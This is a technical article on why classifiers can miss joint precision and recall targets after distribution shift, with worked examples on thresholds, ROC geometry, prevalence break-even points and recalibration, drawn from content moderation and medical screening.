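# Precision and Recall Targets Under Distribution Shift: When No Decision Threshold Meets Both

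## Scores, thresholds and the two targets

A binary classifier, such as a spam filter or a disease screening test, sorts inputs into two classes, positive and negative. Most binary classifiers give each input a score, which is higher the more likely the input is to be positive, and flag every input whose score reaches a threshold. Operators often set targets for both precision, the share of flagged inputs that are positive, and recall, the share of positive inputs that are flagged. They pick a threshold that meets both targets on labelled data, then use it on data that differ in some way, a difference called distribution shift. The classifier may then miss one or both targets, and in some cases no other threshold would have met both.

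In an invented example, a detector scores 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 120 messages, of which 80 are harmful (true positives) and 40 are harmless (false positives). It lets through the other 880, of which 20 are harmful (false negatives) and 860 are harmless (true negatives).

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80/120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the detector flags, here 80/100, or 0.80. It is called sensitivity in medical papers and the true-positive rate in others. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags, here 40/900, or 0.044. Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate, or 0.956 here. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all messages that are harmful, here 0.1.

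Recall looks only at harmful messages and the false-positive rate only at harmless ones, so neither depends on how common harmful messages are. Precision mixes the two classes and does depend on it. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, write the relation, which follows from Bayes' theorem, as

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

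For the detector this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), which gives 0.67 again.

### Moving the threshold

The same detector, on the same messages, gives these results at six thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 14 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.016 |
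| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.044 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 97 | 388 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.431 |

Raising the threshold can only remove messages from the flagged set. Recall therefore falls or stays level, because its denominator, the 100 harmful messages, is fixed. The false-positive rate behaves in the same way. Precision's numerator and denominator can both shrink, so the result depends on which messages drop out. Usually the harmless ones drop out faster and precision rises, as it does here from 0.1 to 0.9. Between 0.9 and 0.95, however, the detector loses 27 harmful messages and only one harmless one, and precision drops from 0.90 to 0.82. A few harmless messages have very high scores (perhaps news reports that quote a threat), and they make up a larger share of the flagged messages at the top of the range. The *Precision-Recall* page in the documentation of scikit-learn,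 a widely used Python library, also notes that if the threshold was too high, lowering it may add only true positives, which raises precision. A detector that misses a precision target at one threshold may therefore still reach it at a lower one.

Two curves show all thresholds at once. The first is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, called an operating point. The area under the curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) gives a short proof. Joining the six points in the table to each other and to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.945.

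The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Unlike the ROC curve, it changes with prevalence, and it always ends at the point where the classifier flags everything, with a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence. Its usual summary is average precision, the mean of the precisions at successive thresholds, each weighted by the recall gained there. Average precision is about 0.73 for the six thresholds plus one that flags every message. Although the detector has a high AUROC of 0.945, its precision is only 0.50 when its recall is 0.90. This is because there are 900 harmless messages, and flagging a tenth of them produces 90 false positives, as many as the harmful messages the detector catches.

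Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. At the threshold of 0.5, F1 is 0.73. F1 is convenient for comparing models but a poor substitute for two separate targets, because a precision of 0.67 with a recall of 0.80 gives the same F1 as a precision of 0.80 with a recall of 0.67.

A calibrated score can be read as a probability. In Sameni's example, about 70% of the inputs with scores near 0.7 should be positive. The detector's scores are not calibrated, since only 10 of the 36 messages (28%) with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 are harmful. The dip in precision at the top of the score range is another sign of miscalibration. With perfectly calibrated scores, precision at any threshold would equal the average score of the flagged messages, which cannot fall as the threshold rises.

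A joint target sets a minimum precision and a minimum recall that one threshold must reach on the same data. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector meets a joint target of 0.8 for precision and 0.7 for recall. If the recall target rises to 0.9, no row of the table meets both targets. Meeting both is difficult because only the threshold can be adjusted. As Sameni puts it, a trained classifier has "only a single degree of freedom at inference time".

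### How people choose a threshold

Many programs flag an input when its estimated probability passes 0.5. Another scikit-learn documentation page, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, argues against relying on that default. It separates estimating a probability from deciding what to do with it, just as estimating the chance of rain is separate from deciding whether to take an umbrella. Doctors looking for tumours would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, so they may want a threshold far below 0.5. In the page's insurance example, the best threshold by the company's own measure of benefit is around 0.02.

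Developers ordinarily choose a threshold using labelled data that the classifier did not train on. A classifier tends to separate its training examples better than new ones, so a threshold tuned on the training examples would look better than it is. The developer scores the held-out data, computes precision and recall at every threshold, and applies a rule. A common rule is to take the highest threshold that keeps recall at or above some floor, such as 0.9. Recall never rises as the threshold rises, so every lower threshold also meets the floor but produces at least as many false positives. Among the six thresholds in the table, this rule gives 0.3.

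When labelled data are scarce, developers often use out-of-fold predictions to choose the threshold. They split the data into parts, train on all parts but one, score the part left out, and repeat until every example has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. *Acoustic cues into a surgeon-assist physical AI for detecting bone penetration* describes a system that detects from sound when a surgeon breaks through bone in the spine. Its developers chose the highest threshold that gave a recall of at least 80% on out-of-fold predictions.

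A model can meet a floor on recall while contributing little, and a second floor, on precision, guards against this. *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus* required a recall of 0.90 on out-of-fold predictions, fixed the resulting threshold of 0.4596, and applied it to a separate test set. Recall there was 0.927, so the target held. Precision was 0.409 and specificity 0.111, which means that the model flagged 89% of the people without diabetes. By the formula above, these figures imply that about 40% of the test set had diabetes, so flagging everybody would have given a precision of about 0.40 without a model. The paper defends the choice because the model is a first screen, with blood tests to follow. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but the recall figure alone does not show how little the model contributed.

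The procedure also assumes that the held-out data resemble future data. *ORDER-DR*, a study of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, set a threshold for a recall of at least 0.95 on validation images from the APTOS dataset. On other APTOS images, recall averaged 0.942, just below the target. On a different dataset, Messidor-2, the same threshold gave a recall of 0.427.

### Three kinds of shift

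The distribution of inputs x and labels y can change in many ways, and little can be done without some assumption about how it changes. Researchers mostly work with three kinds of shift. They differ in what stays fixed: the probability of a label given an input, P(y|x), or the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y).

In label shift, positives become more or less common, but the positives and the negatives each look the same as before. Harmful messages might fall from 100 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000 with no change in their content. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the seasonal rise and fall of flu as an example. Assuming label shift makes sense when the label causes the input. According to *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), flu may become more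 common among people who cough while its symptoms stay the same. Some authors call label shift prior probability shift.

In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the probability that any given input is positive stays the same. The detector might move from an office chat system to a gaming forum, where people write differently but a reviewer would judge any particular message the same way. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a cat and dog classifier trained on photographs and then applied to cartoons. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes "mixed" covariate shift, in which prevalence also changes, from "pure" covariate shift, in which it does not.

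A score reduces a whole message to one number, and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives examples in which such a loss of information breaks the covariate-shift property. Even if each message's chance of being harmful stays the same, the share of harmful messages among those that score 0.7 can change, because a different mix of messages now gets that score.

Concept shift changes what counts as positive for a given input. The platform might rewrite its rules so that jokes about violence, which counted as harmless last month, now count as harmful. Dolin and colleagues give the example of new medical guidelines changing diagnoses. Concept shift is the hardest kind of shift to handle. Dive into Deep Learning shows why with an extreme case in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats". The pictures would be exactly the same, so nobody could detect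 the change without new labels.

These types are idealised, and a real move from one setting to another will often combine several. Definitions also vary a little. Dolin and colleagues hold the inputs fixed under concept shift, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* allows them to change. The taxonomy in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* has a fourth category for all other shifts.

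### Does this threshold still work, and does any?

After a shift, one question is whether the carried-over threshold, the one chosen on the old data, still meets the joint target. Another is whether the target is attainable, meaning that at least one threshold meets it on the new data. People easily confuse these questions because they see only one disappointing pair of precision and recall values.

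In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a simple linear classifier to tell fake news articles from real ones. On a random split of the corpus, precision was 0.993 and recall 0.988. Verma then trained the same kind of classifier on some topics and tested it on others, using its default threshold and no labels from the new topics to adjust it. Recall was still 0.950, but precision fell to 0.701, giving an F1 of 0.807. Verma also tried every threshold against the test labels, and the highest F1 was 0.889. This oracle threshold is useful as a diagnostic, although nobody would have those labels in deployment.

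If the target had been 0.75 for both precision and recall, the carried-over threshold would miss it on precision. The oracle threshold would meet it, because an F1 of 0.889 requires both precision and recall to be at least 0.79. If the target had been 0.9 for both, no threshold would meet it. F1 is never smaller than the lower of precision and recall, so any threshold that met this target would have an F1 of at least 0.9, and the best F1 is 0.889.

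Fake articles made up 46% of the random test set but only 12% of the new-topic one, and this change in prevalence accounts for much of the drop in F1. When Verma discarded real articles until the share was 46% again, F1 at the unchanged threshold recovered to 0.943. Prevalence cannot explain the whole drop, because the reported figures imply that the false-positive rate at that threshold rose from about 0.006 to about 0.055, and label shift alone would not have changed that rate. Verma also reports that average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 and attributes this to a real loss of ranking ability, reasoning that average precision does not depend on the threshold or on prevalence. But Brabec and colleagues show that the area under a precision-recall curve does depend on prevalence, so some of the fall is probably due to fakes being rarer.

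The two findings call for different remedies. If some threshold meets the joint target but the carried-over one does not, the classifier ranks cases well enough and only the threshold is wrong. A modest labelled sample from the new data may be enough to reset it. Recalibration, which maps the old scores onto better probabilities, has much the same effect. Its standard form fits an intercept and a slope, and *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out that this does not change how cases rank relative to one another.

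Recalibration that keeps the cases in the same order does not help when no threshold meets both targets, because the available pairs of precision and recall stay the same. A new threshold only exchanges a miss on one target for a miss on the other. The remaining options are to improve the model or its inputs, relax a target, or change the decision rule, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a person.

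Medical statisticians have a similar rule. A systematic review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, recommends simple recalibration for a model that still separates cases from non-cases well but gets the level of risk wrong, and more extensive revision for a model that no longer separates them. *Learning from drops*, on blood tests for cancer, gives the same advice. The advice is sound for correcting probabilities, but it does not fully determine whether a model can meet joint targets. Researchers often measure separation by AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence, so a fall in prevalence can make a joint target unattainable without changing the AUROC.

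## When a threshold meeting both targets exists

Whether any threshold meets both the precision and recall targets depends on those targets, the prevalence, and the classifier's ROC curve on the data in question, which are related by a single inequality.

### The condition

Let q be the prevalence. Flagged positives make up recall × q of all inputs, and flagged negatives make up false-positive rate × (1 − q). Dividing the flagged positives by everything flagged gives the Bayes formula for precision again:

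precision = (recall × q) / (recall × q + false-positive rate × (1 − q)).

Sameni divides the top and bottom by recall × q, as does Hughes-Oliver (2018), in *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms*. The result shows that, at a fixed prevalence, precision depends only on the ratio of the two rates:

precision = 1 / (1 + (1 − q)/q × false-positive rate/recall).

Now suppose precision must be at least P. Multiplying out the first formula and collecting the recall terms gives recall × q × (1 − P) ≥ false-positive rate × (1 − q) × P, and dividing by P × (1 − q) gives

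false-positive rate ≤ recall × q/(1 − q) × (1 − P)/P.

Each step is reversible, so a threshold that flags at least one item reaches precision P exactly when it satisfies this inequality. The last factor is the number of false positives allowed per true positive, which is 1/9 when P is 0.9. If the detector catches 90 of its 100 harmful messages, it can flag at most 10 harmless ones, however many harmless messages there are. If there are 900, the false-positive rate can be at most 10/900, or about 0.011.

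On the ROC plot, the points with precision exactly P lie on a straight line from the bottom left corner, with slope (1 − q)/q × P/(1 − P). Points to the left of this line have higher precision. Points with recall of at least R lie on or above a horizontal line at height R. The two lines bound a region at the top left of the plot, and both targets can be met exactly when at least one of the classifier's operating points falls in that region. The region's lower right corner is at recall R and a false-positive rate of R × q/(1 − q) × (1 − P)/P. A distribution shift can change whether both targets can be met by moving the ROC curve, or by changing q and therefore the slope of the precision line.

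In the trivial case where the prevalence is at least P, the region extends to the top right corner of the plot, and flagging every input meets both targets.

### Where on the curve to look

*The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* (2009) states the corresponding optimisation problem of finding the highest precision subject to a minimum recall. A joint target is attainable if that precision is at least P. How much of the curve one has to search depends on its shape.

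A ROC curve is concave if it never gets steeper from left to right. The weather forecasting paper *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this essentially means that the chance of an input being positive never falls as its score rises. Perfectly calibrated scores have this property, and so do many uncalibrated ones.

With a concave curve it is enough to check recall R. Precision depends on recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the operating point. As the operating point moves right along a concave curve, that slope can only fall or stay level. Precision at recall R is therefore the best available at any recall of R or more, and if it misses P, every lower threshold misses too. Hughes-Oliver gives a formal proof that a concave ROC curve produces a precision-recall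 curve that never rises with recall. (In a finite sample no threshold may give a recall of exactly R, in which case the one to check is the highest threshold with a recall of at least R.)

When the curve is irregular, a developer also needs to check precision at every recall above the target. The harmful-message detector's curve is irregular because a few harmless messages get very high scores. Suppose the targets are a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.15. Of the six thresholds in the earlier table, the highest that reaches this recall is 0.95, where precision is 0.82. A developer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that no threshold meets both targets. A threshold of 0.9 meets both, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.45.

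Interpolated precision is a standard measure in search-engine research. *Information Retrieval on the web and its evaluation* (2012) defines it at recall r as the highest precision measured at any cut-off whose recall is at least r. A threshold that meets both targets exists exactly when interpolated precision at the recall target R is at least the precision target P.

A plotted curve can also include operating points that no single threshold achieves. Suppose the detector could use only the six thresholds, and the joint target were a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.75. At a threshold of 0.7, it flags 70 harmful and 14 harmless messages, so its recall is too low. At 0.5, it flags 80 harmful and 40 harmless messages, so its precision is too low. Yet a straight line between these two points on the ROC plot passes through the target region. Pic and colleagues explain that an operator can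 reach any point on this line, on average, by choosing at random which of the two thresholds to apply to each input. An even split would flag 75 harmful and 27 harmless messages on average, a precision of 0.74. Mixing thresholds can therefore meet a joint target that no single threshold meets, but two identical messages may be treated differently.

A straight line between two operating points on a precision-recall plot overstates the precision that mixing their thresholds can achieve. The detector has a recall of 0.45 and a precision of 0.90 at one threshold, and a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.50 at another. Halfway along the line between these points, recall is 0.675 and precision is 0.70. Applying each threshold to a random half of the cases gives the same recall on average, but a precision of only about 0.59.

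### How good the classifier must be

When both targets are 0.9 and recall is 0.9, the inequality limits the false-positive rate to 0.1 × q/(1 − q). This limit is 0.1 when half the inputs are positive and about 0.001 when 1% are.

Turning these limits into a required AUROC takes an assumption about the shape of the curve. A common one is that the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with the same spread. To flag 90% of the positives, the threshold must lie 1.28 standard deviations below the positives' mean score. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1, it must lie 1.28 standard deviations above the negatives' mean. The two means must therefore be at least 2.56 standard deviations apart. For scores of this kind, Sameni gives AUROC as Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.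 A gap of 2.56 gives an AUROC of 0.965. The same calculation at other prevalences, and for a softer pair of targets, gives:

| Prevalence | Highest false-positive rate at recall 0.9 | Gap between means (standard deviations) | AUROC needed, both targets 0.9 | AUROC needed, both targets 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.56 | 0.965 | 0.883 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 3.57 | 0.994 | 0.978 |
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 4.37 | 0.9990 | 0.996 |
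| 0.001 | 0.00010 | 5.00 | 0.9998 | 0.9990 |

One minus AUROC is the chance that a random negative outscores a random positive, so the rise from 0.965 to 0.999 requires that chance to fall from 3.5% to 0.1%. Even with both targets relaxed to 0.8, the classifier needs an AUROC of 0.996 at a prevalence of 0.01, which is more than the stricter targets need at a prevalence of 0.1.

Hughes-Oliver gives an example in which a classifier with a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 has a precision of only 0.09, because just one input in a thousand is positive.

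Solving the inequality for prevalence shows how common positives must be for a given operating point to reach the precision target. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) does this for systems that use images to detect damage to a city's structures. Even if a system finds all the damage, a false-positive rate of 10% allows a precision of 90% only where at least 47.4% of structures are damaged, far more than in any normal city. If 5% are damaged, the false-positive rate must be below 0.58%.

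Some researchers conclude that it is a mistake to require both high precision and high recall when positives are rare. Zhang and Zhang argued that software for predicting which parts of a program contain faults is useless without both. In a co-written reply, Dekhtyar (2007) objected that data with many negatives per positive often force a choice between the two, and that low-precision detectors are useful in many domains. The arithmetic supports the point about the trade-off, at least for classifiers of ordinary quality, but whether low precision is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

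### Why AUROC alone cannot settle the matter

The required AUROC values in the table hold only when the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance. A classifier whose ROC curve has a different shape can meet the same targets with a much lower AUROC or miss them with a higher one.

Pic and colleagues note that if one classifier's ROC curve is never below another's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either (both after smoothing to the concave form). The choice between the two classifiers can therefore depend on the targets only if the curves cross.

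Hughes-Oliver constructs a crossing pair. Both classifiers, A and B, give negatives normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Classifier A gives positives normal scores with mean 1.4 and the same spread. Classifier B gives most positives scores far above nearly all the negatives, but it has a long tail of positives with very low scores (formally, each score is 8 minus a lognormal variable). The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 0.2, with B ahead below that rate and A ahead above it. Calculating from these distributions, with half the inputs positive, gives:

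| Classifier | AUROC | Precision at recall 0.6 | Precision at recall 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.47 |

If the joint target is a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, B meets it and A cannot, although A has the higher AUROC. A's curve is concave, so its precision does not rise at higher recalls. Only A can meet a target of 0.6 precision and 0.9 recall. B's curve is irregular, but at recalls above 0.9 B flags practically every negative, so its precision is at most 0.5.

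AUROC alone does not determine whether a classifier can meet both targets. Sameni shows that a classifier with a given recall and specificity at one threshold can have an AUROC anywhere from recall × specificity to recall + specificity − recall × specificity. With a recall and specificity of 0.9, a classifier meets both 0.9 targets at a prevalence of 0.5, but its AUROC could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99. A classifier can also miss the targets with a high AUROC. Suppose 89% of positives score above every negative, and the other 11% score below the top 12% of negatives but above the rest. The AUROC is 0.987, but to reach a recall of 0.9 the classifier must flag that top 12% of negatives, which limits its precision at a prevalence of 0.5 to at most 1/1.12, or 0.893. It narrowly misses the precision target even though its AUROC is above the 0.965 that normally distributed scores would need to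 meet both targets.

The ROC curves of real models can cross too. Lavazza, Morasca and Rotoloni (2025), in *Software Defect Prediction evaluation*, compared two simple models that predict faulty modules in a program called ivy, where 11.4% of modules were faulty. One model used average method complexity and had an AUROC of 0.738. The other used efferent coupling, a measure of how much a module depends on others, and had an AUROC of 0.668. But the second model's curve was higher where the false-positive rate was below 0.114 and recall was above 0.114. By the inequality above, any joint target with a precision of at least 0.6 and a recall above 0.114 lies wholly inside that area. The coupling model is therefore the better candidate for such targets despite its lower AUROC, though it may not reach them, since both models are weak.

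### A quick test with F1

Many papers report the highest F1 over all thresholds but not the whole curve. That number is sometimes enough to rule a joint target out. F1 rises when either precision or recall rises, so a threshold with a precision of at least P and a recall of at least R must have

F1 ≥ 2PR/(P + R).

If the maximum F1 is below the F1 computed from the two targets, no threshold meets both. When both targets are 0.9, the computed F1 is also 0.9, so Verma's best F1 of 0.889 on new topics rules them out. For a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.95, it is 0.869, so the same result does not rule those targets out.

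Passing the test does not show that the joint target is attainable. A precision of 0.83 with a recall of 0.99 gives an F1 of 0.90 but misses a precision target of 0.9. On the ROC plot, the points with a given F1 also form a straight line, which follows from Sameni's formula for F1 in terms of the true and false positive rates. The line for the test value passes through the lower right corner of the joint-target region, and the rest of the region lies above it. Two wedges outside the region also lie above the line, one where recall is high but precision is too low, and one where precision is high but recall is too low. The best F1 may come from either wedge.

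A sufficiently high F1 does show that both targets are met. Since neither precision nor recall can exceed 1, an F1 of F means both are at least F/(2 − F), so both exceed 0.9 once F1 is above 0.947. Between 0.90 and 0.947, F1 is not enough, and precision and recall have to be checked directly. This assumes the maximum F1 is exact, but a maximum found on a small labelled sample has sampling error.

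### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling, a popular way to recalibrate scores, converts a score to log-odds, divides by a positive constant called the temperature, and converts back. A temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75. Like any strictly increasing rescaling, this doesn't change the available operating points.

Let g be a strictly increasing function, and replace each score s with g(s). An input has s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t), so the old threshold t and the new threshold g(t) flag the same inputs. Conversely, take any threshold on the new scores. If it flags any inputs, using the lowest old score among them as the old threshold flags the same set, because g preserves the order. If it flags nothing, so does an old threshold above every score. The rescaling therefore leaves the possible flagged sets unchanged, and with them the possible pairs of precision and recall.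 Hughes-Oliver proves the same property for the ROC and precision-recall curves.

Testing every threshold should therefore give the same best precision-recall pairs before and after temperature scaling. Scaling can still change precision and recall at a fixed threshold. Applying a temperature of 2 but leaving the threshold at 0.9 has the same effect as raising the threshold on the original scores to about 0.988. That may fix a carried-over threshold or make it worse.

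The result assumes that the rescaling is strictly increasing and the same for every input. Isotonic regression, another calibration method, can merge neighbouring scores into ties. This removes thresholds, possibly including the only one that met both targets, and never adds any. A correction that treats groups of inputs differently can change how inputs from different groups rank relative to each other, which creates new operating points.

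Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank when there are more than two classes and the operator uses the probability of one class as the score. For example, if the score is the probability of the first class, an input with class probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 ranks above one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. A temperature of 0.5 leaves the first input's score at 0.50 but raises the second's from 0.48 to 0.63, which reverses their order.

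### The part of the plot that no classifier can occupy

Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, prove that no classifier can achieve certain pairs of precision and recall. The precision in these pairs is too low to be possible, so the result does not limit how high both targets can be set.

Their example has 100 positives and 200 negatives. A classifier with a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 0.2 flags 20 positives and 80 negatives. To keep that precision at a recall of 0.4, it must flag 160 negatives, and at 0.5 it must flag all 200. At a recall of 0.6 it would need 240 false positives, and there are not that many negatives. Precision therefore cannot be as low as 0.2 at that recall. In general, false positives cannot outnumber the negatives, so

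precision ≥ (recall × q) / (recall × q + 1 − q).

This is the Bayes formula with a false-positive rate of 1. The worst possible ranking, with every negative scored above every positive, has this precision at each recall.

The area of the impossible region depends only on the prevalence, q, and equals 1 + (1 − q) × ln(1 − q)/q. It is about 0.31 at a prevalence of 0.5, 0.05 at 0.1 and 0.005 at 0.01. Every classifier has at least this much area under its precision-recall curve. As Boyd and colleagues point out, discarding negatives until the prevalence rises from 0.01 to 0.5 therefore raises the minimum area by about 0.3 with no change to the classifier. They propose subtracting the minimum and rescaling, so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. This makes comparisons between datasets fairer but does not remove all of prevalence's influence.

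A joint target requires precision of at least P, so a lower bound on precision cannot rule it out. A perfect classifier has a precision and recall of 1 at any prevalence above zero. A particular classifier's precision is limited because its scores for positives and negatives overlap. For the harmful-message detector at a recall of 0.9, Boyd and colleagues' lower bound on precision is 0.09. The detector misses a precision target of 0.9 because its false-positive rate of 0.1 limits its precision to 0.50.

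## How each kind of shift changes the answer

A hypothetical classifier with simple score distributions lets us calculate the effect of each kind of shift. The operator chooses the threshold using source data with a prevalence of 0.2. In these data, scores are normally distributed within each class with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for negatives and 3.5 for positives. The target is 0.9 for both precision and recall.

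A threshold of 2.22 lies 1.28 standard deviations below the positives' mean, so recall is 0.90. Only 1.3% of negatives score that high, so precision is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.0106), or about 0.94. Thresholds down to about 1.94 also meet both targets. The operator picks 2.22, the highest threshold that reaches the recall target, and keeps it for new data. The ROC curve is concave here and in all the normal-score variations below, so checking precision at a recall of 0.9 shows whether any threshold meets both targets.

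### Every score moves together

Suppose a new sensor adds 1 to every score. The old threshold now flags 99% of positives but also 11% of negatives, and precision falls to about 0.69. Raising the threshold by 1, to 3.22, restores the original precision and recall because the classifier then flags exactly the inputs it would have flagged before. If a shift applies any other strictly increasing function to every score, applying the same function to the threshold also restores both.

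Changes in medical imaging equipment can come close to this. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) tested a breast cancer classifier on images from scanners not in its training data. AUROC held up, but the old threshold no longer balanced sensitivity and specificity. On one scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.295. Remapping the new scores to match the score distribution from the original scanner raised this figure to 0.651. The remapping needed no labels, and 250 cases were enough.

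This kind of remapping is safe only if prevalence stays about the same, because it makes the classifier flag the same share of inputs as before. The classifier in the worked example flags 19% of its source data, so if only 2% of the new inputs were positive, its precision after remapping could be at most 0.02/0.19, or about 0.105. In Roschewitz and colleagues' breast cancer data, prevalence varied little, from 1.8% to 2.5% of images.

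*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) also found a stable AUROC, 0.98 in both phases of a trial of Google's mammography AI in British screening services. But a threshold set on data from 2016 flagged 11% to 12% of women in 2023, more than twice the share that the first human readers flagged, so the researchers had to raise the threshold.

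Equipment can also affect how well a classifier separates the classes. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, compared three AI systems on images from two manufacturers, and all three had a higher AUROC on Philips images than on GE images. When the researchers set thresholds on GE images and applied them to Philips images, false-positive rates rose by 63% to 442%. A new threshold can bring those rates back down, but it cannot raise the lower AUROC on GE images.

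### Positives become rarer

Now suppose prevalence falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and nothing else changes, which is pure label shift. The threshold of 2.22 still flags 90% of positives and 1.3% of negatives. But there are now 49 negatives for every positive instead of four, so precision is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.013), or about 0.58. No threshold meets the joint target. Increasing the threshold to 2.95 raises precision to 0.9 but lowers recall to 0.71. The AUROC stays at 0.993.

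The condition for attainability also gives the break-even prevalence, below which the classifier can no longer meet both targets. Let F be the false-positive rate at the recall target R, and let P be the precision target. Solving the condition for the prevalence q gives

q = (F × P) / (F × P + R × (1 − P)).

When the two targets are equal, this simplifies to F/(F + 1 − P), which here is 0.0133/0.1133, or about 0.117. The classifier can therefore still meet both targets if prevalence falls from 20% to about 12%, but not if it falls further. An operator can calculate this limit from the source data before deployment, though it holds only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution.

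Above the break-even point, the operator may still need a new threshold. A threshold of 1.95 meets both targets at a prevalence of 0.2, but at a prevalence of 0.15 its precision is only 0.87. Raising the threshold to 2.22 increases precision at the lower prevalence to 0.92.

A rise in prevalence does not harm this joint target, since recall stays the same and precision improves. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) describes a similar asymmetry in a procedure that selects promising candidates, such as molecules for laboratory tests. The procedure is meant to keep the expected share of negatives among the selected candidates below a chosen limit. If negatives make up 20% of the source data and 80% of the new data, the actual share can approach 40% when the limit is 10%. The procedure uses the source data to estimate how many negatives will score highly, and with negatives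 four times as common, that estimate can be four times too low. The limit holds if negatives are at least as common in the source data as in the new data and their scores have the same distribution in both.

### Positives score closer to negatives

The positives can also change. People who send harmful messages might learn to avoid the words a detector picks up. Suppose the positives' mean score falls from 3.5 to 2.5, while prevalence stays at 0.2 and the negatives' scores do not change. To flag 90% of positives, the threshold must fall to 1.22, and 11% of negatives also score at least that high. Precision is then about 0.67, so no threshold meets both targets. With this much overlap, prevalence would have to be at least 0.53 to meet both.

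At the carried-over threshold, a drop of 1 in only the positives' scores is easy to confuse with a drop of 1 in every score. Both reduce recall to 0.61 and leave precision above its target, at 0.92 if only the positives' scores fall and 0.996 if all scores fall. Lowering the threshold to 1.22 restores the original precision and recall if all scores have fallen. If only the positives' scores have fallen, it raises recall to 0.90 but reduces precision to 0.67. The negatives' scores distinguish the two cases, since their mean is −1 if all scores have fallen and 0 otherwise. Most inputs are negative, so even unlabelled scores would show the difference.

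### Groups with different score scales

New data may mix groups of inputs that the classifier scores differently. Suppose half the new inputs resemble the source data and the other half score 2 points higher, with a prevalence of 0.2 in both groups. A threshold of 2.22 meets the joint target in the first group, and a threshold of 4.22 meets it in the second. To reach an overall recall of 0.9, a common threshold can be no higher than 2.65, where overall precision is only about 0.63. At that threshold, the first group has a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.80, while the second has nearly all its positives flagged but a precision of 0.49.

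Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, show how to trace such a problem by writing the pooled AUROC as a weighted average over pairs of groups, with positives from one and negatives from the other. In the example, the AUROC is 0.993 within each group. Positives from the second group almost always outscore negatives from the first, but positives from the first outscore negatives from the second only 86% of the time, which lowers the pooled AUROC to 0.961.

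*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an extreme example. The groups are numbered, and each input's score is four times its group's number, plus 1 if the input is positive. The scores separate the classes perfectly within every group, but with ten equally large groups, each half positive, the pooled AUROC is only 0.55. A single threshold for all groups with a recall of 0.9 has to flag all the positives in nine groups and all the negatives in eight, for a precision of 9/17, or 0.53.

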